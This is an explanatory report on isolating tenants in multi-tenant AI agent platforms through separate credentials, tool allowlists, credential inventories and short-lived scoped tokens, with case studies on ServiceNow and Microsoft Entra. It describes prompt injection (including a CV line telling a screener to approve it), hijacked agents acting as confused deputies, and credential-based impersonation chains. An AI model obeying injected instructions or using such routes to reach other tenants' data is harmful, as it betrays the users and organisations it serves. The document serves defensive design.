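# Separate credentials and per-agent tool allowlists on multi-tenant AI agent platforms

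## How a compromise in one tenant reaches another

A multi-tenant AI agent platform runs AI agents for many customer organisations on shared infrastructure. Each customer is a tenant, whose data and agents must stay separate from those of other tenants. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call to complete a task. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a customer record or sending an email. Most tools act on another system, such as a customer database or a mail provider, and that system accepts the call only with a credential. A credential is a secret or signed token that proves identity or grants access.

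Platforms share infrastructure largely to save money. Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that if every tenant had its own search indexes, models and tools, costs would rise with the number of tenants rather than with actual use. But an attacker who breaks into one tenant's part of a shared platform may then reach another's. This is a form of lateral movement, an attacker's progress from a first compromised account, agent or tenant to others.

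Two controls make it harder for a compromise to spread from one tenant to another. The platform can ensure that no credential works for more than one tenant. It can also give each agent a tool allowlist, which lists the tools that agent may call and any limits on their use, and refuse all other calls. Both controls apply the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. Silverlock writes in *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 paper from the network company Cloudflare, that the principle is as old as access control. Companies often review the permissions of human staff once a quarter, but an agent may start, finish its task and disappear within minutes.

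### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose an employee of one tenant asks its support agent why a customer's refund has not arrived. The steps below follow the general loop in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The example adds a gateway and a credential store on the platform's side.

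1. The employee signs in and types the question. The platform ties the request to that user and that tenant.
2. The agent sends the language model the question, any text it has already gathered, and the tool definitions. A tool definition is the name, description and argument schema by which a tool is presented to the model.
3. The model returns the name of a tool and values for its arguments, say a record-reading tool and a customer number.
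4. The agent passes the call to the gateway, the component through which tool calls travel. The gateway checks the agent's identity and looks for the tool on its allowlist.
5. If the call passes, the platform takes a credential from the credential store, the component that keeps the tenants' credentials, and attaches it to the request.
6. The outside service checks the credential, applies its own rules and returns a result. The result goes back to the model as further text, and the loop repeats from step 2 until the task ends.

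Many platforms handle tool traffic through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that agents use to discover and call tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits when it released the July 2026 version. A typical deployment involves more than a user and an application. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, includes a host program and one or more clients among the parties, and the trust between them may cross company boundaries. The July version puts the tool's name in a header of each request, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without reading its body. But MCP does not supply the allowlist. Silverlock notes that the protocol's authorization layer defines no policy for individual tools or their arguments, so the program running the agent or the tool server has to enforce one.

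Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted agent service that is a working example of steps 4 to 6. The model calls MCP tools through a proxy, which receives a token tied to the session. The proxy uses that token to fetch the matching credential from a vault, then calls the outside service. Neither the model nor the program that runs it handles the credential. Kasselman and colleagues require this separation because a model that can read a credential can also disclose it.

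The credential in step 5 is usually an API key or an OAuth access token. An API key is a fixed string that a service issues and then accepts from whoever presents it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents because they convey no identity, typically last a long time and are awkward to replace. An OAuth access token comes from an authorization server, often after a user has approved the access in a browser. It can specify which agent holds it, which user the agent acts for, which service should accept it and which actions it permits. However, the issuer doesn't have to define these details narrowly, so a single OAuth token can work for every tenant on a platform, just as a single API key can. A credential of either type that is used this way is a shared credential.

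### Where an attacker can start

An attacker can hijack an agent without breaking into anything, by placing instructions in text the model will read, such as an incoming email or a support ticket. This is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing the screening system to approve it. David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, as many engineers do. SQL injection is an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command, and it has a proper fix because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no inherent line between instructions and data, so prompt injection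 may never have a fix of that kind.

A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Agents fit this description well because they often call tools with their own credentials rather than the user's permissions, a weakness that Arceo and Narsing list among the standard faults of agent systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by agencies from five countries, describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because every action ran under a trusted identity.

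Testing the agent more thoroughly does not remove the problem. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) observes that the same input can produce different tool calls on different runs, so passed tests can bound the failure rate but cannot show that the agent will never fail. The paper therefore assumes, for design purposes, that the attacker decides every tool call and every argument. David C similarly defines the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Models do resist many injections, but this is the right assumption for working out how far a successful one can go.

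An attacker can also start with a stolen credential, without using the agent at all. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file or a crash dump and uses it for unrelated calls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that theft becomes possible when organisations keep agents' keys static, share them across several agents or protect them poorly. The theft may also happen at another company. Vercel, a web hosting company, had granted access to a vendor, and an attacker used that access to enter Vercel's systems and, Trend Micro reported, reach secrets belonging to some of Vercel's customers.

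The third possibility is that an attacker breaks into the credential store and gets many tenants' credentials at once, as happened in part at Composio (2026), a company that connects agents to outside applications.

Hijacking an agent can let an attacker steal credentials. In an earlier design of Anthropic's service, code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, so an injection that got the model to read its own environment was enough to expose them. An attacker could then use those credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions and assign them work. An attacker can also move between agents. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker who has compromised a component of a support agent moves on to the neighbouring agents for billing and refunds.

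Separate credentials are meant to stop an attacker who compromises one tenant from reaching another. If the outside service accepts a credential only for tenant 7, neither a hijacked agent nor someone who steals the credential can use it on tenant 8. An allowlist is meant to stop an agent from using tools that its task doesn't require, regardless of what the model has read. Unless the list also limits a tool's arguments, it doesn't restrict which tenant an allowed tool acts on.

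### Forty tenants and twelve tools

A hypothetical platform has 40 tenants, each with a support agent, a billing agent and a reporting agent. Each type of agent needs four of the platform's 12 tools, with no overlap between types. The support agent, for example, needs tools to read customer records, search tickets, reply to tickets and send email.

A tenant-tool pair is one tool used on one tenant's data. The platform has 40 × 12 = 480 such pairs, and any one agent needs four. Counting pairs is a crude measure of harm because it treats searching a ticket and issuing a refund as equal, and it misses what tools can do in combination. Microsoft's security guidance from July 2026 describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, whose connections look low-risk individually but not together. The count is still good enough for comparing arrangements of credentials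 and allowlists.

The count assumes that every tool lets the caller name the tenant as an argument, which Baig and colleagues describe as the usual way to build multi-tenant software. It also assumes that a credential covers all 12 tools unless the platform has narrowed it. The service checks that the named tenant is in the caller's entitlement, the set of tenants whose data that caller is authorised to reach. A shared credential passes this check for all 40 tenants, so one successful injection exposes all of their data.

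What an agent can actually do is its effective permission: the result of combining the allowlist, the scope of the credential and the outside service's own rules. Leaving those last rules aside, let *T* be the number of tenants for which a credential works, *C* the set of tools it covers, and *A* the set of tools on the agent's allowlist. Then:

- a hijacked agent reaches *T* × |*A* ∩ *C*| pairs, since each call must satisfy both the allowlist and the credential;
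- a thief with the credential reaches *T* × |*C*| pairs.

Without an allowlist, *A* is simply all 12 tools. The results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Hijacked agent | Stolen credential | Compromised store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential, no allowlist | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Shared credential, with allowlist | 160 | 480 | 480 |
| One credential per tenant, no allowlist | 12 | 12 | 480 |
| One credential per tenant, with allowlist | 4 | 12 | 480 |
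| As above, with each credential limited to one agent's four tools | 4 | 4 | 480 |

Separate credentials account for most of the reduction. Giving each tenant its own cuts the reach of a hijacked agent from 480 pairs to 12, all in the tenant where the attack began. An allowlist alone cuts it only to 160, of which 156 belong to other tenants. The attacker can no longer issue refunds through the support agent, but can still read customer records and send email for all 40 organisations. Even careful allowlists don't separate tenants that share a credential, though they do reduce the number of things that can go wrong in each one.

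The allowlist matters more once the credentials are separate. It cuts the pairs available to the hijacked agent from 12 to the four its work requires, and it can block tools, such as code execution, that might help an attacker obtain more credentials.

The figures for a hijacked agent also depend heavily on the tools taking the tenant as an argument. If the tools took the tenant from the user's verified identity instead, the 480 and 160 in the first two rows would drop to 12 and 4, even with a shared credential. The figures for a stolen credential would not change, because the outside service would still accept it for every tenant.

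The last column stays at 480 because dividing access among credentials does not help when they are all stored in one place. Forty credentials that each cover 12 tools add up to 480 pairs, and so do 120 credentials that each cover four. This assumes that the attacker gets the credentials in usable form, which the design of the store can affect. Separate credentials still help with recovery. Microsoft warns that secrets shared between agents make revocation slow and incomplete and make it impossible to tell which agent did what. On the invented platform, revoking the shared credential stops all 120 agents, whereas revoking one tenant's credential stops three.

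In the second row, which combines a shared credential with an allowlist, a hijacked agent reaches 160 pairs, but someone who steals the credential reaches 480, the same number as without an allowlist. Only the gateway checks the allowlist, and a thief can bypass the gateway by calling the outside service from any computer that can connect to it. An audit that only confirms that the gateway refuses forbidden calls therefore tests the first column of figures, for hijacked agents, but not the second, for stolen credentials.

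Arceo and Narsing found the same limit in a different part of the system. They built a test platform with three tenants and sent it 300 searches in which a user of one tenant looked for another's documents. Nearly all the searches returned something the user should not have seen when there was no authorization check, and none did once the check was added, even when the agent's loop ran on the customer's side. With the loop there, however, the protection depended on the customer's program calling the checked version of the search. A compromised program could call the unchecked version and expose other tenants' documents again, so they moved the whole loop onto the server.

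To close the gap, a platform can force all outbound traffic through its own network boundary. Silverlock argues that controlling tool calls is useless if the agent can still open a connection to any internet address. This boundary restricts the agent, but not a thief using a stolen credential from elsewhere. Microsoft wants every downstream service to check roles and scope again on each call instead of trusting the component that sent it. If a credential is stolen, that check can block only what the credential doesn't permit, so the limit on tools has to be part of the credential itself, as in the last row of the table. Three agents with different tools can then no longer share a credential, so the invented platform has to manage 120 instead of 40. Each outside service also has to offer permissions fine enough to match four tools.

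## Finding credentials that several tenants share

To find the shared credentials it needs to replace, a platform needs an inventory with one row for each credential. Each customer sees only its own configuration, where a credential that works for every tenant looks like any other. The platform's operators see more, but the credential store omits keys that developers typed into code or tool settings, and a list of keys doesn't show whose data each one opens.

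### What to record about each credential

Each row needs six entries:

1. What the credential is and where its copies are. The inventory should cover API keys, OAuth tokens, certificates and service-account passwords, including those in code, tool settings and saved connections. It should identify each one by a label and leave out the secret itself.
2. Which services accept it, including test systems and the platform's own endpoints.
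3. Which tenants it reaches through those services.
4. Which agents use it, including agents that nobody has run for months.
5. Who can add or replace it.
6. When it expires.

The third entry shows whether one credential opens several tenants' data, which depends on where the credential works, not on how many copies exist. A database password that works for 40 tenants is shared even if the only copy is in a well-guarded vault, while a key to one tenant's mail account is not shared even if staff have copied it to five servers. Forty separate tokens in the same vault are not shared credentials either, although an attacker who breaks in may get them all.

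To fill in the third entry, the operator can look up the permissions that the outside service has attached to the credential, and then test them. A tester sets up two dummy tenants, takes the credential the platform uses for one of them and requests a harmless record that belongs to the other. The request has to go straight to the outside service, because a thief who has the credential can bypass the gateway.

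That test can miss a secret that appears separately in each tenant's configuration but has the same value everywhere. The operator can find such secrets by fingerprinting every secret and looking for matches between tenants. A keyed hash is safer for this than an ordinary one because nobody can reproduce it without a second secret. With ordinary hashes, someone who stole the inventory could guess weak secrets and check the guesses against it.

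The fifth entry is easy to leave out. Someone who can add a new credential to an account can get the same access as someone who steals the existing one, and can often choose how long the new credential lasts. If an administrator's role includes that right for an account with access to 40 tenants, the role also gives access to all 40.

### How tenants come to share a credential

Sometimes a vendor builds a default secret into its product, so every customer starts with the same one. Thousands of separate customer environments may then hold interchangeable copies of it.

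Perhaps more often, the platform has a single service account that can see every customer's data, and relies on its own code to pick the right customer. In the Help Net Security interview *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Itamar Apelblat of the security company Token Security describes a hypothetical support system built this way. One agent reads a ticket, takes an account number from its text and asks another agent to reset that account's password. The second agent has permission to reset anyone's password, and neither agent checks whether the person who wrote the ticket may act for that account. Both agents do what their developers intended, but an attacker can reset another customer's password by putting that customer's account number in a ticket.

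The same pattern exists on a smaller scale inside single organisations. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes agents in Foundry, Microsoft's agent-building service, that may rely on one highly privileged identity for a whole project. It also describes automated workflows that use their embedded connections regardless of who triggers them. If a platform served several customers from one such project, the project's identity would be a shared credential.

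Customers can also share a credential through the company that publishes an agent. Each customer installs the agent in its own systems and grants it permissions there, but the publisher keeps the credential that lets it act as the agent. Each customer's records show a separate agent with its own permissions, even though the publisher's one credential works for all of them.

In the last form, each tenant has its own credential, but a program reuses one tenant's credential for another. For example, the program signs in for tenant 7, keeps the token or open connection to save time, and then uses it to answer a request from tenant 8. The outside service still accepts the token only for tenant 7's data, but tenant 8's agent is now using it. The fourth entry of the inventory can reveal this if the operator also lists every cache and checks how programs look things up in it. A cache that stores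 tokens by tool name alone will mix up tenants. Storing them by tenant, user and tool should prevent this. Reused database connections carry a similar risk.

### One secret in every ServiceNow instance

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for IT support and other internal requests. Each customer has its own copy, called an instance. In January 2026 AppOmni, which sells security products for this kind of software, disclosed a vulnerability (CVE-2025-12420) that its researcher Aaron Costello had found in ServiceNow's AI agents.

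ServiceNow's chatbot can take messages from outside programs such as Slack. The outside program proves its identity with a fixed secret, and ServiceNow then matches the person who wrote the message to a ServiceNow account. When ServiceNow extended this arrangement to AI agents, it made two mistakes. It shipped the same secret in every instance, and it matched people to accounts by email address alone, with no second check such as a code from a phone. Anyone with the secret and an employee's email address could act as that employee, at any customer where the new connections were active.

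The two mistakes were much worse together than either would have been alone. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow treated a caller who had only the secret as unauthenticated. If each customer had had its own secret, the weak email check would have endangered only the customers whose secrets had leaked. The inventory should count a tenant as reached if a service accepts the credential there, even if the credential alone gives very little access.

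The agents determined what an impersonator could do next. ServiceNow had given every customer a ready-made agent with a tool that could create records in any table of the customer's database. Costello, impersonating an administrator, used it to create a new account with full administrator rights. The tool required confirmation before it acted, but the attacker could confirm in the administrator's name. The agent had to be active, but it didn't have to be deployed in any chat channel. Limiting which tables the tool could write to would have blocked this route, though not the impersonation.

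AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secret and removing the ready-made agent. GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), a public database entry with ServiceNow's own description, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow updated the instances it hosts, but customers who run the software themselves had to install at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of the Now Assist AI Agents application, and 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. AppOmni doesn't say in its account whether each customer's new secret is different, and if it isn't, customers still share a credential.

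ServiceNow said in January 2026 that it knew of no attacks on customer instances using the flaw, according to *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* (Willing, 2026). A US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assessment dated 14 January also recorded none. But Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs don't show whether someone had impersonated the user. An investigator would have to notice other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address in the transaction logs. The lack of known attacks is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for a flaw that leaves obvious traces.

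A customer could have carefully completed its own inventory and still missed the problem, because within one instance the secret appeared to reach only one tenant. ServiceNow could have caught it by comparing two instances. A customer can only ask its vendor, for each secret that came with the product, whether any other customer has the same one.

### A publisher's credential in Microsoft Entra

Organisations use Entra, Microsoft's identity service, to manage the accounts of their staff and programs. Each organisation has at least one separate directory, which Microsoft also calls a tenant. An extension called Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own accounts. It became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's engineering notes, *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026).

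In Entra, an organisation creates agents from a template called a blueprint. Each agent gets an account called an agent identity, which holds its permissions. Only the blueprint has credentials. When an agent needs to call a service, its software uses the blueprint's credential to obtain a token for that agent.

Microsoft allows an agent identity to receive tokens only in the tenant where it was created. But a company can publish a multitenant blueprint, which customers can add to their own tenants and use to create agents there. Although each token is valid in only one tenant, the credential used to get the tokens works in every tenant that has added the blueprint.

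Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) demonstrated the consequence on 18 June. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, set up a scenario with two tenants, one for a corporation and one for its subsidiary. The corporation published a blueprint for personnel agents. The subsidiary used it to create an agent that issued locked-out staff temporary passes to sign in without a password.

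In this scenario, the attacker started with an account that could manage agents in the corporation's tenant, and used that account to add a new credential to the blueprint. The blueprint had no agents in that tenant, so the change seemed harmless there, but Entra also accepted the credential in the subsidiary's tenant. The attacker could then act as the subsidiary's agent, and used the agent's power to issue passes to take over an account with the highest administrator role. The secret that Datadog added was valid for about 15 months.

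The attack didn't depend on the fact that both tenants belonged to one company. The subsidiary's administrator had only consented to the blueprint, as any customer of an outside publisher would, and Entra required no other link between the tenants. The attacker could take over the second tenant this way only because the agent had a dangerous permission. With a harmless one, the attacker would still have gotten into that tenant.

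Compass Security (2026), a company that tests clients' security, found the same structure in experiments. Anyone with the blueprint's credential could sign in to a customer's tenant as the blueprint, create new agents there and use permissions that the customer had approved for the blueprint's agents. Compass also ran about 460 tests to find out who can change what. A blueprint's owners could add credentials to it, as could anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role and programs with the right permissions. Sponsors, the people who answer for an agent's purpose, could not. These results belong in the fifth entry of the inventory, and they make a longer list than the one or two technical owners an operator might expect.

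Datadog Security Labs reports that Entra allows up to 250 agent identities per blueprint in each tenant, whereas an ordinary application has one identity per tenant. If all 40 tenants of the hypothetical platform installed its blueprint, up to 10,000 identities could depend on the same credentials. An auditor who only counted identities would miss this sharing. Datadog stresses that third-party applications already carried the risk of credentials shared across tenants. It compares its demonstration to the Midnight Blizzard incident, in which attackers used a compromised application from one tenant to gain elevated privileges in another.

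Microsoft documents this behaviour as part of the design. It warns that compromising a blueprint's credentials affects every agent under it, and calls the number of blueprints "a security boundary decision". In its best-practice guide, Microsoft tells organisations not to reuse a credential across unrelated blueprints, to prefer certificates or managed identities to secrets in production, and to replace certificates at least once a year. These steps make theft less likely, but they do little against someone who has the right to add a credential and so doesn't need to steal one.

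Microsoft had fixed a related flaw by 9 April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* showed that people with the Agent ID Administrator role could take over program accounts unrelated to agents. The fix came before Datadog's demonstration but didn't prevent it, because managing blueprints is what the role is for.

An attacker may not need to compromise a publisher. The security company Proofpoint showed how an attacker could publish a malicious blueprint and persuade someone at another organisation to approve it. IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* describes the work as a proof of concept, not an observed campaign. According to TechRadar's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, Proofpoint also found that a blueprint has the same identifier in every tenant that approves it. This is useful for an inventory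 because a publisher or an investigator can match the blueprint's agents across tenants.

A customer can see only part of this from its own tenant. Datadog Security Labs explains that the publisher's credentials don't appear there. The customer's sign-in logs show what type of credential the blueprint used, but only after someone has used it, so a spare that an attacker has added but not yet tried doesn't appear in them. Compass found that the permissions an agent inherits don't appear on the agent's own record. To work them out, an administrator has to compare the blueprint's settings with the permissions that the customer's tenant has granted to the blueprint.

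Datadog suggests that customers create their own version of the blueprint in their own tenant if they can, so that they control its credentials. If they can't, it advises them to treat any permission they give the agent as a permission given to the publisher. In that case, the publisher's name belongs under "who can add or replace it" in the customer's inventory.

### Hard-coded credentials and unused agents

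The available figures suggest that an inventory will turn up many credentials nobody is looking after. In the Help Net Security interview, Apelblat discusses research by Token Security on what it calls agentic chatbots. The research found that 65.4% of them had never been used, although their credentials still worked, and that 51% of the chatbots' external actions used hard-coded credentials (written directly into code or settings) instead of OAuth.

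Token Security sells products for managing the identities of AI agents, so it gains if companies find these numbers alarming. The interview gives no sample size, so it is unclear whether the numbers describe companies in general or only those whose systems Token Security had examined. They are more useful as a reason to check for shared credentials than as an estimate of what a given platform will find.

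They also don't measure sharing, since a hard-coded key may open only one tenant's mail account and a properly issued OAuth token may work for every tenant. Hard-coding puts credentials where the credential store's own list won't show them. Apelblat says this happens because the person who connects a chatbot to a tool is often a business user who knows only passwords and API keys, and because a fixed key is the quickest way to get a demonstration running. If that's right, an operator should search the settings of individual tools as well as the code.

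Unused agents belong in the inventory because an attacker may be able to use them. In the ServiceNow case, an impersonator could still use an agent that was active but not deployed anywhere. AppOmni recommends reviewing agents that have gone unused for more than 90 days, which ServiceNow's administration tool flags as dormant, and Microsoft advises a quarterly search for agents that are inactive or have no sponsor. A shared credential keeps working for the tenants it reaches after an agent that uses it is switched off. The operator also has to revoke the credential, after checking the fourth entry to see which other agents depend on it.

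### Five rows from the 40-tenant platform

Suppose the operators of the hypothetical 40-tenant platform inventory its credentials and find, among others, the five below. The third column ranks them by how many tenants' data each can reach.

| Credential and copies | Accepted by | Tenants reached | Agents that use it | Who can add or replace it | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database service account, one copy | Customer database | 40 | 40 support, 40 reporting | Database administrators | Never |
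| Secret for incoming chat messages, 40 identical copies | Platform's chat endpoint | 40 | 40 support | Engineers who edit the installation template | Never |
| Certificate on the platform's Entra blueprint, one copy | Entra, in 15 customers' tenants | 15 | 15 reporting | Blueprint owners, holders of two administrator roles, some programs | In 11 months |
| OAuth token for tenant 7's accounts, one copy in a cache | Accounting service | 1 | 40 billing (should be 1) | Platform's sign-in service | In 1 hour |
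| API key for tenant 12's mail, five copies | Mail provider | 1 | 1 support | Tenant 12's administrators | In 90 days |

The database account and the chat secret both reach 40 tenants. The operators should probably replace the database account first, because it gives direct access to customer records, whereas a thief with the chat secret would also need some weakness in how the platform identifies users. The choice is close, though, because the chat secret is stored in 40 customers' configurations, where many more people could steal it.

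The blueprint certificate expires in 11 months, but its expiry gives little protection while an owner or administrator can add another credential at any time. The operators need to let fewer people add credentials and set an alert for any new credential on the blueprint.

The accounting token ranks low because it opens only tenant 7's data, but the next column shows that 40 billing agents can use this token, which was meant for one. Replacing it wouldn't help, because the cache would share the new token in the same way, and that token might belong to a different tenant. The operators have to change how the cache stores tokens.

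The mail key is not shared between tenants. A thief could find any of its five copies, but each gives access only to tenant 12.

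## Issuing a separate credential to each tenant and agent

The first entry in the hypothetical platform's inventory is a database account that can open the records of all 40 tenants and never expires. Tokens issued on request would be a better replacement than 40 passwords, one per tenant. Separate passwords would end the sharing, but a thief could use a stolen one for months. With tokens, an agent that needs a customer record proves its identity and gets a token that works for a few minutes, for one tenant, at one service.

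The steps below follow tenant 7's support agent as it looks up a customer for one of tenant 7's employees.

### Proving which agent is asking

Each agent needs a unique name. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent, which stays the same for as long as the identity exists. A widely used format comes from SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for naming programs and issuing certificates to them. The support agent's SPIFFE ID might be `spiffe://tenant-7.example/agent/5c20`, where "tenant-7.example" is the trust domain, which identifies whoever vouches for the name.

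In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton (2026) adds that a platform must never reuse a retired agent's identifier, because the new agent might inherit the old one's permissions. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the draft is exploratory and doesn't represent the company's plans.

Designs differ on how long an identity should last. Carleton's agents may keep theirs for months. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that creates a new certificate each time an agent starts and deletes it when the agent stops, by default after five idle minutes. A platform can do both by keeping one identifier per agent, so that permissions and logs stay attached to it, and issuing a new certificate and key for each run.

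SPIRE, the software commonly used to run SPIFFE, checks a program before certifying it so that other programs can't claim its name. This check is called attestation. SPIRE confirms which machine the program is on, then which process is requesting the certificate. If both match what the operator registered, SPIRE issues a certificate that ties the agent's name to a key. The agent needs no initial password, so nobody has to put one in its settings. In the design described in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), the certificate lasts an hour by default, and the agent must then pass the checks again.

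Attestation shows which program is running but not what its model has read, so a hijacked agent still passes. It may not show which model the program uses either. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, points out that an operator can replace an agent's model without invalidating its credential.

### Establishing the tenant and the user

The platform has to identify an agent's tenant from its own records. If the agent could name its tenant in the request, an attacker who hijacked the agent could name a different tenant.

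Carleton's draft requires a platform that serves several customers to use a separate issuer for each. An issuer is the service that signs tokens, and it has its own name and published keys. For example, tenant 7's administrator configures an outside service once to trust tenant 7's issuer and sets what the tenant's agents may do. The service then accepts new agents from that issuer without registering each one.

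If all 40 tenants shared an issuer, every outside service would have to find the tenant's name in each token and apply it correctly. Carleton notes that some services can check only whom a token is about and which service it is for. If each tenant has its own issuer, a service that trusts only tenant 7's issuer rejects tenant 8's tokens without having to check the tenant's name. A proposed extension to MCP recommends a separate signing key for each tenant but does not require it.

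Tenants with separate issuers can still depend on a shared credential. If one internal program can request signatures from all 40 issuers, whoever steals that program's credential can get tokens for every tenant. Microsoft's multitenant blueprints have the same structure. The operators should list the internal program in the inventory as reaching 40 tenants.

If the agent acts for a user, the token must also name the user. These tokens are usually JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed lists of named statements called claims. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in a claim called `sub`, for subject, and the agent in `client_id`. Sweeney also puts the user in `sub` but puts the agent in `act`, for actor. Carleton covers only agents acting on their own behalf, and so puts the agent in `sub`. An auditor who reads `sub` without knowing which convention the platform follows could mistake an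 agent for a person.

A token that identifies both the user and the agent lets the service limit the agent to what that user may see. If the token identifies only the agent, the service has to give the agent everything any of its users might need.

### Exchanging proof for a token

The agent now has proof of its own identity and the user's, but it still needs a token that the customer-records service accepts. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard, defines how a program can exchange one token for another at an authorization server. The program sends a subject token, which shows whom the new token is for, and can add an actor token, which shows who will use it. In the example, the subject token comes from the employee's sign-in and the actor token from the support agent. The server checks both, applies its policy and issues a new token, normally with narrower permissions.

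The server also has to check that the two tokens belong together. Sweeney describes a weakness reported to the OAuth working group in February 2026. The standard allows a compromised intermediary to submit a subject token from one delegation and an actor token from another, and the server then signs a token recording a delegation that never happened. On the hypothetical platform, this could pair a user of tenant 8 with an agent of tenant 7. Comparing the tokens' issuers would catch that, but not a mix-up between two users of tenant 7. For that case, Sweeney proposes a signed receipt each time one agent passes authority to another.

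Token exchange is harder when the service belongs to another company, because that company's authorization server has to trust whoever signed the incoming token. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a new method that uses the identity provider the customer's staff already sign in with. The agent asks that provider for a grant, then exchanges it for an access token at the other company's authorization server. The customer's administrators set the policy, and employees don't have to approve anything in a browser.

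Few services accept such grants yet, according to *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* by Christian Posta of Solo.io, which sells a gateway for agents. Posta lists GitHub, Slack, Salesforce and Jira as services that don't support token exchange with a company's identity provider. For these services, each user has to approve access once in a browser, and the platform has to store the resulting tokens. Hartman lists GitHub as able to issue short-lived tokens, but those belong to an app that an organisation has installed on chosen repositories, while Posta means tokens that act for a particular person. A platform can often get an app token without a browser, but GitHub then can't identify which user made the request.

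### Restricting the token and binding it to a key

A token's audience is the service that should accept it. The agent names the service in its request, the authorization server writes that name into the token's `aud` claim, and the service rejects any token whose `aud` claim names a different service. If the support agent's token for customer records leaks, the mail provider won't accept it.

A records service that holds all 40 tenants' data has one name, so all 40 tenants' tokens carry the same audience, and the service still has to tell tenants apart by the issuer.

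The `scope` claim lists permitted actions. Scopes are often broad, such as access to all of a user's files. A newer standard, RFC 9396, allows more detail. Sweeney describes an example token that permits reading and listing files in one folder, for at most ten calls, until a set time. These limits work only if the component that receives the token enforces them.

Even a narrow token is usually a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) changes that:

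1. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. It sends the public key when it asks for a token, and the authorization server puts that key's fingerprint in the token.
3. For every call, the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the method and address of the request.
4. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint.

Someone who finds the token in a log can't produce the DPoP signature needed to use it. DPoP doesn't help if the thief also copies the private key. It also doesn't stop an attacker who hijacks the agent, because the agent signs the attacker's requests with its own key.

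### A token for tenant 7's support agent

The token that the agent finally presents to the records service might contain these claims. The table omits the "https" prefix from web addresses.

| Claim | Value | What it tells the records service |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | tenant-7.auth.example | Tenant 7's issuer signed this, so only tenant 7's records are available |
| `sub` | user-3381 | The employee who asked the question |
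| `client_id` | `spiffe://tenant-7.example/agent/5c20` | The support agent |
| `aud` | records.platform.example | Only the records service should accept it |
| `scope` | customers.read | The agent may read customer records but not change them |
| `iat` | 1796115600 | Issued on 1 December 2026 at 09:00 UTC |
| `exp` | 1796115900 | Expires at 09:05 |
| `jti` | 9b1e47 | A number unique to this token, which logs can record instead of the token itself |
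| `cnf` | Fingerprint of a public key | The caller must sign with the matching private key |

The records service has to check the signature and each of these limits. If it reads the tenant from an argument in the call and ignores `iss`, a token issued for one tenant will work for all 40.

A thief with this token also needs the private key, and can then reach *T* × |*C*| = 1 × 1 = 1 tenant-tool pair for at most five minutes. The hijacked support agent still reaches four pairs, because it can request a separate token for each of its four tools. It can also replace each token when it expires, until the platform stops issuing new ones to it.

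Carleton's draft handles retirement this way. The platform stops signing statements for the agent, which then keeps access for at most the lifetime of its last signed statement plus that of the last token obtained with it. If each lasts five minutes, the agent loses access within ten. Carleton also forbids refresh tokens, which would let an agent keep renewing its access without fresh proof of identity. Sweeney recommends a lifetime of 15 minutes and sets an upper limit of an hour.

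### Whether the agent should hold a credential

An agent need not hold its own token. A service called a credential broker can instead issue it short-lived credentials or attach credentials to its requests. Hartman, of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, submitted a proposal for such a broker, CB4A, to the Internet Engineering Task Force in March 2026 as an Internet-Draft. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone may submit and that lapse after six months. The CB4A broker has one component that decides whether to grant access but cannot touch credentials, and another that only delivers them.

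The draft describes three models. In the proxy model, the agent sends its request to the broker, which attaches the real credential, forwards the request and returns the answer. In the minting model, the broker uses a long-lived credential to obtain a short-lived token and gives the token to the agent, which calls the service directly. In the wrapping model, the broker gives the agent the long-lived secret itself and schedules its revocation.

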